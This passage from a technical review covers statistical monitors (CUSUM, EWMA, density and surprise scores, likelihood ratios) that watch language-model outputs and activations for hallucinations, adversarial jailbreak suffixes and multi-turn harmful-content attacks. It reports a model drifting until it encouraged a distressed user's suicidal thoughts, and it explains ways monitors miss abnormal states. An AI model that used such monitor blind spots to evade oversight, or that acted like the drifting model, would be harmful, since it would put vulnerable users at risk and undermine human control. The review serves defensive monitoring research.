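where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change. To compute it, take the logarithm of how much more probable an observation is under the new distribution than under the old one, and average this over observations from the new one. The result measures how much evidence each observation supplies, in units called nats. A chart that may raise only one false alarm in γ observations has to collect about ln(γ) nats before it stops, and it receives *D* nats per observation, so it needs about ln(γ)/*D* observations.

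For a Gaussian score that shifts up by one standard deviation, the logarithm of the probability ratio is *z* − 0.5, which is what a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 adds at each step. Here *D* is 0.5, so with a run length of a million the bound is 27.6 observations, slightly more than the CUSUM's actual delay of 24. The formula isn't a strict minimum for short delays because it leaves out constant terms, whose share of the total shrinks as the run length grows.

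CUSUM attains the bound only when it adds up the true log-likelihood ratio. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, works out how much longer detection takes with any other score. The average run length grows roughly as e^(ω*h*), where ω depends on how the increments vary in normal operation. The delay is roughly *h*/*m*, where *m* is the mean increment after the change. For an average run length of γ, the delay is therefore about ln(γ)/(ω*m*). The product ω*m* never exceeds *D*, and equals it only if the score is the log-likelihood ratio, apart from its scale and zero point.

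If the real shift is two sigma, a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 accumulates 1.5 nats per observation out of a possible 2, so its detection delay is a third longer than the best possible. If the real shift is smaller than *k*, the sum still drifts downwards after the change, and an alarm can take a very long time.

Without examples of the dangerous state, an operator can't know its distribution and has to choose *k* by guessing how large the change will be. Kraevskiy and Prokhorov (2026), in *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE*, instead average the likelihood ratio over many possible sizes of change. They use the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, a relative of CUSUM that adds up the evidence for every possible starting time, whereas CUSUM keeps only the most likely one. They set the limit from a target average run length, so a bad guess about the size of the change delays the alarm but doesn't add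 false alarms. They tested this on artificial data and images of digits, not on language models.

### How fast can a monitor detect a hallucination?

Itkin applied this theory to RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The task is to raise an alarm soon after the first hallucinated token. The test set has 2,700 answers, 943 with at least one hallucination. For each token, the detectors use 33 features: text statistics, scores for whether the source material supports the text, and the probabilities the generating model gave to its tokens. None of these features are activations, so the study tests the charts but not their use on internal states.

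Detecting hallucinated tokens suits a change-detection method reasonably well. A hallucinated token follows a faithful one only 0.4% of the time but follows another hallucinated token 91% of the time, so a hallucinated passage lasts 11 tokens on average. Itkin estimated the divergence between the features of hallucinated and faithful tokens at 3.5 nats. If false alarms are 100 tokens apart on average, Lorden's formula gives a lower bound on the detection delay of ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

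The best detector was a recurrent network, which reads the features in order and retains information from earlier tokens. It outputs the probability that the current token is hallucinated. Itkin converted this probability to log-odds and fed the result into a CUSUM, with *k* halfway between the average log-odds of faithful and hallucinated tokens. The table gives the results for an average run length of 100 tokens.

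| Detector | Mean delay when caught, in tokens | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, limit on its output | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A CUSUM built from simple Gaussian models of the 33 features took about 41 tokens to detect a change, longer than any detector in the table. The models treat the features as independent, which they are not, so the chart was adding up the wrong likelihood ratio.

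The learned CUSUM had the shortest delay, 11.5 tokens, but that figure covers only the onsets it caught, and it caught the fewest. A detector that catches only obvious cases will tend to look fast. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the answer, the average delay rose to 56–66 tokens. The false-alarm rate was also high for practical use. The answers average about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens means more than one per clean answer on average. To flag only 1% of clean answers, the rate per token would have to be about a hundred times lower, and the detectors would catch even fewer onsets.

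Most of the speedup came from a better score for each token. Switching from the linear classifier to the decision trees, which also look at one token at a time, saved 12.9 tokens. Feeding the trees' output into a CUSUM saved another 4.5. Replacing the trees with the recurrent network saved 1.9 more, a difference that could be due to chance. Accumulation accounts for about a quarter of the improvement. An operator whose per-token score is mediocre would probably gain more from improving it than from adding a chart, although a CUSUM takes very little compute.

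The best delay is still about nine times the floor. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the learned score, which captures only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats available per token. Rescaling the score doesn't change this number. Adding a feature that compares the answer with five alternative answers didn't help either, although it carried new information. The floor is also uncertain, because Lorden's formula leaves out terms that are not negligible when the answer is a single token, and the calculation treats neighbouring tokens as independent.

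One reason for the gap is that hallucinated tokens differed from faithful ones mainly in how widely their features varied. A shift in the averages accounted for only 0.40 nats of the difference, and a CUSUM that adds up a score for a shifted average cannot use the rest. When Itkin ran a CUSUM on the change in the features' variances and correlations, it caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the decision trees, though only for answers from open models. A Hotelling-type statistic computed on the recurrent network's 64-number memory did worse than the simple score, taking 18.1 tokens and catching 22% of onsets. Summing squared deviations over 64 dimensions adds noise, so the alarm limit has to be higher.

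### Correlated observations

Textbook run lengths assume that each observation is independent of the last. Internal states are correlated, because neighbouring tokens belong to the same sentence and attention carries information from one to the next. With a limit on single observations, this correlation mostly makes false alarms cluster. It is a more serious problem for a CUSUM, which treats a run of slightly high scores as evidence of a change, because correlation can produce such runs when nothing has changed.

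Suppose each normal score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on. The sum of many such scores has three times the variance it would have if they were independent. To keep the same long average run length, *h* must be about three times as high, which also roughly triples the delay. In Itkin's data, the learned scores on consecutive faithful tokens had a correlation of 0.94. Standard theory for correlated data would predict a delay of about 126 tokens, but the observed delay was 11.5. The theory fails here because it describes long delays, while the detector caught the onsets within the 22 or so tokens over which the scores stay correlated. Neither textbook formula gives a usable limit in this case.

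*Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T² chart* (Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner, 2025) describes two standard remedies for autocorrelation. The operator can fit a time-series model and chart its prediction errors, which should be nearly independent, or chart the original observations with limits that allow for the autocorrelation. The second approach did consistently better for T² charts on Gaussian data.

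Prediction errors can lose information about a lasting change, because a chart of them shows something close to a single spike. With a correlation of 0.94, a lasting one-sigma shift first produces a prediction error of 2.9 standard deviations. The model then adapts to the new level, and later errors average only 0.18 standard deviations. Modelling the activations themselves is also difficult in practice, since a time-series model in which each of 4,096 activations depends on all 4,096 at the previous token has 16.8 million coefficients. Either remedy is more realistic for a single anomaly score.

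Itkin avoided the formulas by joining all the clean answers into one stream, running each detector over it and counting the alarms. This works for any kind of correlation, as long as the reference data keep the tokens in their original order. But checking an average run length of a million tokens takes several million normal tokens.

Overlapping windows create correlation between scores even where there was little before. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (2026) describes a monitor that scores 64-token windows, starting a new one every 32 tokens, so neighbouring windows share half their text. It compares each window only with reference windows from a similar position in the answer, because normal scores drift as an answer gets longer. This corrects for the drift but not the overlap. The paper calls its running sum "CUSUM-shaped" and offers no proven false-alarm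 guarantee. Kraevskiy and Prokhorov also used overlapping windows in their experiments. They set the alarm limit using windows that overlapped in the same way, which keeps the false-alarm rate consistent, but the theory behind their short detection delays no longer strictly applies.

Another option is to limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole run. A CUSUM on an endless stream of normal data will eventually raise a false alarm, however high its limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues that caps the probability of a successful run ever raising an alarm at a chosen value, whatever the run's length. It compares the probability of the whole sequence of scores in failed runs with that in successful runs, so it can allow for correlation between scores. But it has to estimate both probabilities from labelled runs, and an operator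 looking for an unknown kind of failure has no failed runs to use.

### CUSUM on token entropy

Most published uses of CUSUM inside a single request work on the model's output probabilities. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a detector for adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker's software optimises and appends to a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Newer suffixes read fluently, so a filter for improbable text often misses them. As the model reads the prompt, the detector tracks the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which measures how uncertain the model is.

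The reference set is unusually small and easy to collect because it is just the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator puts before every user message. The detector computes the median and a robust measure of spread for the entropy over these tokens, uses them to standardise the entropy at each user token, and runs a one-sided CUSUM with *k* = 0 on the standardised values. If the sum crosses the limit, the detector marks the token after the last reset to zero as the start of the suffix.

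Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the CUSUM detector on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, which they chose so that the text of both groups was about equally improbable overall. On LLaMA-2-7B, its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.46 for a score based on the average improbability of the text. Of the detector's alarms, 79.6% fell inside the attack suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for methods that score short windows of text. CUSUM's ability to locate a change is an advantage because a reviewer can go straight to the suspicious part of a long prompt.

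With *k* = 0, there is no slack to pull the sum back towards zero in normal operation, so it wanders, and its maximum tends to grow with the length of the prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues got better results on all six models with *k* = −0.5, which adds half a unit to the sum at every token and falls outside the classical method. This may have worked because normal user messages had lower entropy than the system prompt. But a suffix also makes a prompt longer, so part of the improvement could come from detecting length. Operators who want to copy the method should first test it on long harmless prompts.

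A CUSUM alarm indicates a lasting change, but that change may be harmless. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the textbook CUSUM, based on a log-likelihood ratio, to the entropy of a model's reasoning steps. The chart detects the step at which the model goes from uncertain to confident, which is a normal part of solving a problem.

### CUSUM and EWMA on activations

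Few studies test either chart on activations, and the main ones accumulate the output of a trained classifier rather than an anomaly statistic learned from normal operation alone. The most direct test is *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which monitors conversations in which a user leads a model towards harmful content over several turns. At each turn, it reads the activations of Qwen2.5-7B at layer 19, measures them along five directions related to refusal, and combines these measurements with 64 learned features. A small network trained on labelled conversations turns these into a risk score. A CUSUM then accumulates the difference between that score's log-odds and their average in harmless conversations.

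When the sum is close to its limit, the full system also simulates how the conversation might continue. Yan and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured how the results changed on XGuard-Train, a set of attacks that last about five turns on average. The rates below are per conversation, and the warning time is the number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful answer.

| Version | False alarms | Attacks caught | Warning time |
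|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7.9% | 88.7% | 1.11 turns |
| Without CUSUM | 13.8% | 93.8% | 1.49 turns |
| Without simulation | 10.2% | 75.4% | 0.53 turns |

Without the CUSUM, the monitor raised more false alarms but also caught more attacks, and caught them earlier. Raising the limit on single-turn scores would also reduce false alarms, catch fewer attacks and delay the warnings, so this comparison doesn't establish Yan and colleagues' conclusion that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms. A fair test would set both versions to the same false-alarm rate, as Itkin did. The attacks also lasted only about five turns each, which gives a chart little time to accumulate evidence.

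EWMA has a better record in practice, for smoothing the scores of activation probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages a probe's output over a sliding window of tokens during training and switches to an EWMA in deployment because the EWMA is easier to compute. The smoothing is meant to treat content as harmful only when the probe's output stays high over consecutive tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe of this kind with λ = 0.5 and used the highest value of the average as the score for the whole text. With that weight, the last three tokens make up 87.5% of the average, so the chart removes one-token noise but can't detect a slow drift.

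Other probes learn what to retain from earlier tokens. Alfano and colleagues gave their cyber-misuse probe a small recurrent memory and compared it with a probe that scores each token on its own. The two did about equally well when trained on 10,000 labelled pieces of conversation, but with up to a million, the recurrent probe was better at locating the harmful part of a conversation. It also raised fewer false alarms in coding sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, although few sessions were that long and the estimate is very uncertain. A learned memory needs far more labelled data than a CUSUM, which has two settings.

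### Slow drift over a conversation

Accumulating charts should be most useful when a model's internal state drifts gradually from normal. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) document such drift in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations while it answered as its usual assistant self, and separately while it played hundreds of other characters. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space, and a model's position along it indicates how assistant-like its current state is.

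Other AI models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed in the assistant range when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

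Lu and colleagues did not run a control chart on these positions, but their data give some idea how one would perform. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position at the next answer, but only about 10% of the change from the previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. The apparent drift may therefore largely reflect conversations that become steadily more personal or strange. A CUSUM would still respond, because the scores would stay high from turn to turn, but it would be tracking the subject of the conversation as much as any change in the model.

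The link between drift and harm is also moderate. Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B and the other models take on a role in the first turn, then gave them a harmful request in the second. Distance from the assistant position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39–0.52. Models playing an angel or a demon were about equally far from the assistant position, but the demon gave more harmful answers. States close to the assistant position very rarely led to harm, so a chart on this direction could help identify conversations that need no further checks. However, its alarms would include many harmless conversations, some with distressed users whom an abrupt interruption could harm.

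### How much one conversation can reveal

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested CUSUM, EWMA and three other detectors on conversations of 100 turns. In each turn, the user reported an event, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question with an exact answer. When given the whole conversation, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B answered about 60% of the questions correctly during turns 1 to 5, but only about 10% from turn 21 onwards. The detectors monitored accuracy and several measures of answer quality, not activations.

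Some of these measures improved as the model got worse. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, the similarity between its repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model was consistently working from a wrong record of events. Accumulating a score over time won't help if the score doesn't worsen when the model does. The decline also began at the first turn, so the conversation had no normal period that could be used to set a limit.

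To separate the detectors' weaknesses from this early collapse, Şenol gave the models a correct summary of events at each turn and made the questions harder at scheduled points. A CUSUM on accuracy averaged over 20 turns detected 6 of 18 such changes for Llama-3 and 1 of 18 for Gemma within 33 turns. These low rates were partly due to its design, because it could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and some changes came at turn 34. A CUSUM on the unaveraged values later detected 14 of 18 changes for Llama-3 but also raised false alarms in 3 of 12 conversations without a change.

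The larger obstacle is that one conversation contains little information. If a model is normally right 80% of the time, the standard error of its accuracy over 20 turns is about 9 percentage points. Şenol calculates that accuracy must drop by 24 points for a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate to detect the change 80% of the time. Keeping the same overall false-alarm rate across 67 successive checks raises this to 38 points. In simulations of the actual detectors, one conversation was enough to detect only drops of about 50 points, while the scheduled changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30. Combining six conversations at each turn reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10.

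These figures apply to a signal with one right-or-wrong result per turn. A model's internal state provides thousands of numbers at every token, so a chart that tracks activations could in principle detect a change much sooner, if the anomaly statistic captures it. Combining conversations helps only when the same change affects all of them, as after a faulty software update. If a single user is gradually persuading a model to ignore its safety training, combining that user's conversations with others would dilute the signal.

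Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for charts at this wider level. Xie proposes scoring each completed interaction, for reliability or safety, for example, and running a change detector over the stream of scores. An alarm would mean that the system's behaviour has shifted, perhaps because of a model update, a new group of users or changes in the documents it retrieves. The operator could then recalibrate the system, send cases to human reviewers or suspend a feature. Xie also stresses that interactions depend on one another, since users react to earlier answers, so limits that assume independence are unsafe here too.

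Xie's article presents an argument and no experiments. It treats internal representations as an optional addition because they differ between models and outsiders often cannot read them. A company that runs its own model can read them, but an update can still shift normal activations along with the behaviour the chart is meant to follow. After each update, the operator would have to collect new reference states and set new limits before interpreting an alarm.

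## Surprise under a model of normal activations

Control charts score a state by its distance from normal, while surprise scores it by its probability. The monitor fits a probability model to the activations in the reference set, computes the density *p*(**x**) that this model gives to a new state **x**, and takes the negative logarithm:

surprise = −ln *p*(**x**)

Each tenfold drop in density adds about 2.3 to the surprise. A density is a probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed 1, which makes the surprise negative. A surprise value therefore means little until the operator compares it with the values for normal states.

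Surprise comes from a second model that describes the language model's activations, whereas the probability of each output token comes from the language model itself. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* explains why token probabilities are a poor sign of a model's health. The negative log-probability of a sampled token equals, on average, the entropy of the distribution it came from, so the difference between the two averages zero whether the model is reasoning well or badly. A model stuck in a loop may predict each repeated token with near certainty, so no token looks improbable even if the internal states are unlike any in the reference set.

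### With one Gaussian, surprise and distance agree

The simplest density model is a single Gaussian with the mean **μ** and covariance **Σ** of the reference set. For *d* features its density is

*p*(**x**) = (2π)^(−*d*/2) |**Σ**|^(−1/2) exp(−T²/2)

where T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance and |**Σ**| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. Taking the negative logarithm gives

surprise = T²/2 + ½ ln|**Σ**| + (*d*/2) ln 2π

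The last two terms are the same for every state, so surprise and Mahalanobis distance rank individual states in the same order. With matching control limits, they raise the same alarms. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9, the points with T² values of 4.2 and 80 have surprises of 3.1 and 41, respectively.

The two families differ only when the density model is richer than one Gaussian. Suppose half the traffic is French conversation, where a single feature averages −10, and half is computer code, where it averages +10, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The overall mean is 0, so a state at 0 has a T² of 0, the lowest possible. A mixture of two Gaussians gives that state a surprise of 51, compared with 1.6 for a state at the mean of either group. An operator whose traffic falls into groups therefore has good reason to use a richer model, if there is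 enough data to fit one.

### Kernel densities and nearest neighbours

A kernel density estimate places a small Gaussian bump on every reference state and averages the bumps. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) applied this to the activations of one layer of a neural network to choose test inputs that differ from the training data. They called the negative log density "surprise adequacy". For classifiers, they compared each input only with training inputs that the network had put in the same class, because an image can be ordinary among all the training images but unusual among those classified as cats.

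Their second version uses distances instead of a density. It finds the training state nearest to the new state within the same class, then divides the distance between the two by the distance from that training state to the nearest one of any other class. A high ratio means the new state is far from its own class relative to the gap between classes. This version needs classes, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model writing free text.

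Kim and colleagues reported AUROCs of up to 1.00 for detecting adversarial images of handwritten digits and up to 0.95 for small colour photographs. But they trained their detectors on the surprise scores of 1,000 normal and 1,000 adversarial images, so the detectors had seen examples of the attacks. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) used the raw scores on 100 separately trained copies of a digit network. The distance ratio averaged 0.97 on adversarial images and 0.84 on realistically corrupted ones, and the kernel density averaged 0.92 and 0.78. Across the retrained copies, the kernel density's result on adversarial images ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. An operator who updates a model should therefore measure the detector's performance again, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

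In a larger replication, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) ranked test inputs by several scores and measured how early the misclassified ones appeared. A random order would score about 50%. The table gives averages on ordinary test data, with all surprise scores computed separately for each class.

| Score | Digits | Clothing | Photographs | Film reviews |
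|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own confidence | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% |
| Distance ratio | 92.5% | 76.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.9% | 64.3% | 56.1% | 65.8% |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 89.6% | 64.1% | 52.7% | 56.0% |
| Kernel density | 87.5% | 61.0% | 49.8% | 55.8% |

The richer density models did worse than a single Gaussian per class on all four datasets. Kernel estimates with many features are also numerically unstable. The usual remedy is to discard neurons that vary little, which risks losing the most informative ones. If the calculation still fails, Weiss and Tonella's software returns a surprise of 0, which a live monitor would treat as perfectly normal.

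The network's own confidence did best by a wide margin, but this test favours it. Confidence measures how close an input is to the boundary between classes, where most mistakes happen, and an input can be near a boundary without being unusual. When Weiss and Tonella instead used the scores to choose examples for retraining, the distance ratio and the Mahalanobis distance did better than a confidence score on corrupted film reviews.

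With thousands of features, a kernel density depends almost entirely on the distance to the nearest reference state. Suppose there are 4,096 independent standard Gaussian features and the kernels are about as wide as the data, as the usual rule for setting their width makes them. Each reference state then contributes exp(−*D*²/2) to the density, where *D* is its distance from the new state. The exponents of different reference states typically differ by dozens, so the nearest state contributes almost the whole sum. A monitor might as well compute the distance to that state directly.

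The local outlier factor, which Markus Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, adjusts such distances for local crowding. It estimates the density around a state from the average distance to its *k* nearest reference states, with a correction that stops very short distances from dominating. It then divides the average density around those neighbours by the density around the state itself. A value near 1 means the state is about as isolated as its neighbours. For example, reference states for code might typically be 1 unit apart and those for French 10 units apart. A new state 10 units from the nearest code states would then get a factor of about 10, while one 10 units from the nearest French states would get about 1, although a fixed limit on distance would treat the two alike. The method needs no classes, but it must store the reference states and search them for every new state.

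### Normalising flows and probabilistic circuits

A normalising flow is a neural network *f* that transforms the reference data into something close to a standard Gaussian and can run in reverse. Under such a model,

surprise = ½‖*f*(**x**)‖² − ln|det *J*(**x**)| + constant

where *J*(**x**) is the matrix of derivatives of *f* at **x**. The first term measures distance from the centre after the transformation. The second corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around **x**. Mahalanobis distance is the special case in which *f* is linear, because the stretching is then the same everywhere. A flow can also bend the space to follow curved or separate groups of states, at the cost of many more parameters to fit.

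A probabilistic circuit builds a density over many features from simple densities over single features. Product nodes multiply the densities of separate sets of features, and sum nodes take weighted averages of densities, which lets the circuit represent distinct groups of states. In *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) used one to detect hallucinations in four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. A small network compresses the last token's state in the final layer to 128 numbers, which the circuit takes as input. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models for this method and for the improbability of the output tokens.

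| Questions | Circuit | Token improbability |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversation) | 0.95–0.98 | 0.55–0.56 |
| SQuAD v2.0 (reading) | 0.97–0.98 | 0.61–0.62 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.91–0.98 | 0.76–0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.66–0.81 | 0.47–0.53 |

The circuit did far better, but unlike the token score, it was trained on labelled hallucinations. Its training objective rewards high density for factual states and penalises hallucinated states unless their density is lower by a set margin. The compressing network is trained at the same time, so it can move hallucinated states into low-density regions wherever they started. The system therefore works much like a probe whose output has the form of a density. The labels are hard to remove from this design because, if the objective only rewarded high density for factual states, the compressing network could map every state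 to nearly the same point and make them all look normal.

### Unexpected transitions between layers

A state can also be improbable because of how it develops from one layer to the next. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using only normal text as reference. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder turns the activations into 16,000 latents. The method averages each latent over all tokens, drops those that are active on too much ordinary text, and keeps the ten strongest of the rest.

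The method uses the reference texts to count how often latent *j* is among the ten at one layer when latent *i* was among the ten at the layer before. These counts give an estimate of the probability *p*(*j* | *i*), with a small allowance for pairs that never occurred. A new text's score is −ln *p*(*j* | *i*) averaged over all 100 pairs at each step between layers, then over all the steps. Because each latent has ten successors that share the probability, even a perfectly predictable text scores about 2.3. The average also treats the pairs separately, so it does not measure the surprise of the whole set of latents.

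Transitions between layers carried information that single layers lacked. A simpler version, which only checked whether a text's latents had occurred in the reference set, had a mean AUROC of 0.84 for latents at one layer and 0.92 for pairs at adjacent layers. Sequences across three layers did no better than pairs. Using the autoencoder also improved detection. Another sequence model, which predicts the next layer's latents, averaged an AUROC of 0.91 on latents but only 0.75 on the strongest raw activations.

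Shaheen and Mendelson designed the score to keep a specialised assistant on its subject. They tested whether it detects off-topic text and included no dangerous requests. Many of the apparent errors were reasonable. For example, when business news was the reference, the technology articles that scored as most normal were mostly about technology companies' earnings. A harmful request on the assistant's usual subject could score as normal for the same reason.

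### The most probable state can be abnormal

In high dimensions, a state can have a high density and still be unusual. All these scores would miss it, because they treat low density as a sign of something unusual and high density as reassuring. For example, a standard Gaussian with 4,096 independent features has its highest density at the mean, where every feature is 0. But the squared length of a random state is a sum of 4,096 squares that average 1 each, so the state's length is close to √4,096 = 64. Almost all normal states have lengths between 62 and 66. The region near the mean contains practically no states, despite its high density, because its volume is so small.

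The surprise at the mean is 3,764, while normal states average 5,812 with a standard deviation of about 45. The surprise at the mean is therefore about 45 standard deviations too low, and the usual control limit would miss it because it only flags high values. A fault that replaced every activation with its average would produce this state, and T² would be 0.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that this explained a puzzling failure of image models. A normalising flow trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to its own training data. Yet when researchers drew samples from the flow, none looked like house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a two-sided test. It averages the surprise of a batch of inputs and raises an alarm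 when this average is either too high or too low:

|average surprise of the batch − average surprise of the training data| > ε

They set ε by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out normal data, so that about 1% of normal batches would exceed it.

With this limit, the test flagged 42% of the batches that contained two house-number pictures and all of the batches that contained ten. But one image model trained on clothing assigned nearly the same range of densities to pictures of letters as to pictures of clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of letter batches even with 25 pictures in each. If anomalous and normal states have the same surprise, a test based on surprise alone cannot separate them, whether it looks for unusually high or unusually low values.

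For a single Gaussian, the two-sided test amounts to adding a lower limit on T², which takes almost no extra work. The lower limit remains useful when the features are correlated. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of features, the diagonal sum of squares at the mean is still seven standard deviations below its average. Larger batches are harder to obtain. An operator could treat the tokens of one request as a batch, but neighbouring tokens are correlated, so they would have to set ε by sampling whole requests rather than individual tokens.

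What counts as typical is less clear with richer models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that the idea is hard to extend beyond simple cases, such as independent features, without losing the property that nearly all normal data have about the same surprise. It proposes checking instead whether the transformed data look like white noise, with no correlations left. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) uses flows because their transformed data should be Gaussian, so typical inputs should have a length near √*d* after the transformation. Nalisnick and colleagues tried a length test of this kind on a flow trained on pictures of clothing. It flagged 96% of two-picture batches of letters but no batches of handwritten digits, even with 25 pictures each. Their own test flagged all the digit batches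 of that size. The length test may have missed the digits because flows don't always produce truly Gaussian output, or because length ignores the stretching term in the formula for surprise.

### Surprise depends on the coordinates

If a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a value of 0 has a surprise of 0.9 and a value of 4 has a surprise of 8.9. Replacing each value with the share of the distribution below it turns 0 into 0.5 and 4 into 0.99997. The new feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere and every value has a surprise of 0. The transformation is reversible, so it loses no information, but the score can no longer be used to distinguish any state from any other.

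*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that this is a general problem. A reversible transformation lowers the density where it stretches the space and raises it where it squeezes the space. A similar construction makes the density uniform for any number of features, and then typicality tests fail too. The paper also proves that a suitable transformation can give almost any ranking of states. With two or more features, it can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even a flow that turns the reference data into a perfect Gaussian doesn't guarantee that dangerous states end up far from the centre.

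The puzzle of the high-density mean also comes partly from the choice of coordinates. If the monitor uses only the length of each 4,096-feature state, the density peaks at a length of about 64 and falls to zero at the mean, which makes the mean the most surprising state.

Operators choose whether to monitor raw activations, activations scaled to equal length, sparse-autoencoder latents or angles, and this choice can change which states rank as most surprising. Reversible linear transformations of the features don't affect the ranking, because they add the same constant to every state's surprise. One might object to Le Lan and Dinh that the residual stream is not an arbitrary set of coordinates, because later layers read it through largely linear operations. This is a reason to prefer raw activations to an unusual rescaling, but it doesn't imply that dangerous states will have low density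 there, since models aren't trained to give them low density.

The score for transitions between latents avoids part of the problem because it uses probabilities of discrete events, which don't change when someone rescales the activations. Le Lan and Dinh note that such probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories. Shaheen and Mendelson take the categories from the autoencoder's dictionary. They blame the dictionary for weak results on a set of 150 narrowly defined customer requests, many of which activate the same latents.

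### Likelihood ratios need a named alternative

A likelihood ratio compares two densities for the same state:

score = ln *q*(**x**) − ln *p*(**x**)

Here *p* is the density of normal states and *q* is the density of the states to be detected. A reversible change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio also detects at least as many cases as any other score at the same false-alarm rate. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, apply to classifiers in particle physics. Both advantages require the operator to specify *q*.

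Scores that seem to avoid this choice still make it implicitly. Plain surprise is the likelihood ratio in which *q* is uniform, so that anomalies are equally likely anywhere in the chosen coordinates. With a Gaussian *p*, the other familiar scores also correspond to particular alternatives:

- If *q* has the same covariance and a shifted mean, the ratio is a weighted sum of the features, which is a linear probe.
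- If *q* has the same mean and *c* times the covariance, the ratio is ½(1 − 1/*c*)T² plus a constant. For *c* above 1, it ranks states exactly as T² does.
- If *c* is below 1, the ranking reverses and the states closest to the mean are the most suspicious.

Mahalanobis distance is the best possible score for anomalies that scatter more widely than normal states in every direction. A probe is better for detecting a shift in a known direction.

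An operator who has no examples of the danger can use a broad background distribution for *q*. Le Lan and Dinh list several candidates, including normal data with added noise and a wider collection that contains the normal data. Shaheen and Mendelson compared their transition score with a ratio of this kind, computed from the probability of the text rather than from activations. They used a copy of the model fine-tuned on normal text for *p* and the original model for *q*. The table gives AUROCs for the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

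| Normal text | Text to detect | Transitions, 2B / 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B / 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 0.92 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 0.97 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| One type of news | Three other types of news | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| 150 kinds of customer request | Requests outside those kinds | 0.74 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.85 |

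(The news figures are averages over four tests, each with a different type of news as normal.)

The ratio separated very different kinds of text almost perfectly, but did much worse than transitions at separating types of news. This is consistent with the lemma, which assumes that *p* and *q* are the true distributions of normal and anomalous cases. Here both were estimates, and *q* described text in general rather than the other types of news. The ratio also requires fine-tuning a second model and running both on every request.

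Le Lan and Dinh cite a concurrent study that also concludes that no test can beat chance against a completely unspecified alternative. The two papers disagree about why image models fail in practice. The concurrent study assumes that normal and anomalous images never overlap, and attributes the failures to poorly estimated densities. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density could produce the same failures. Better density models should improve monitors based on surprise if the concurrent study is right, but if Le Lan and Dinh are right, the operator also has to specify what kind of anomaly matters.

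### LatentBiopsy

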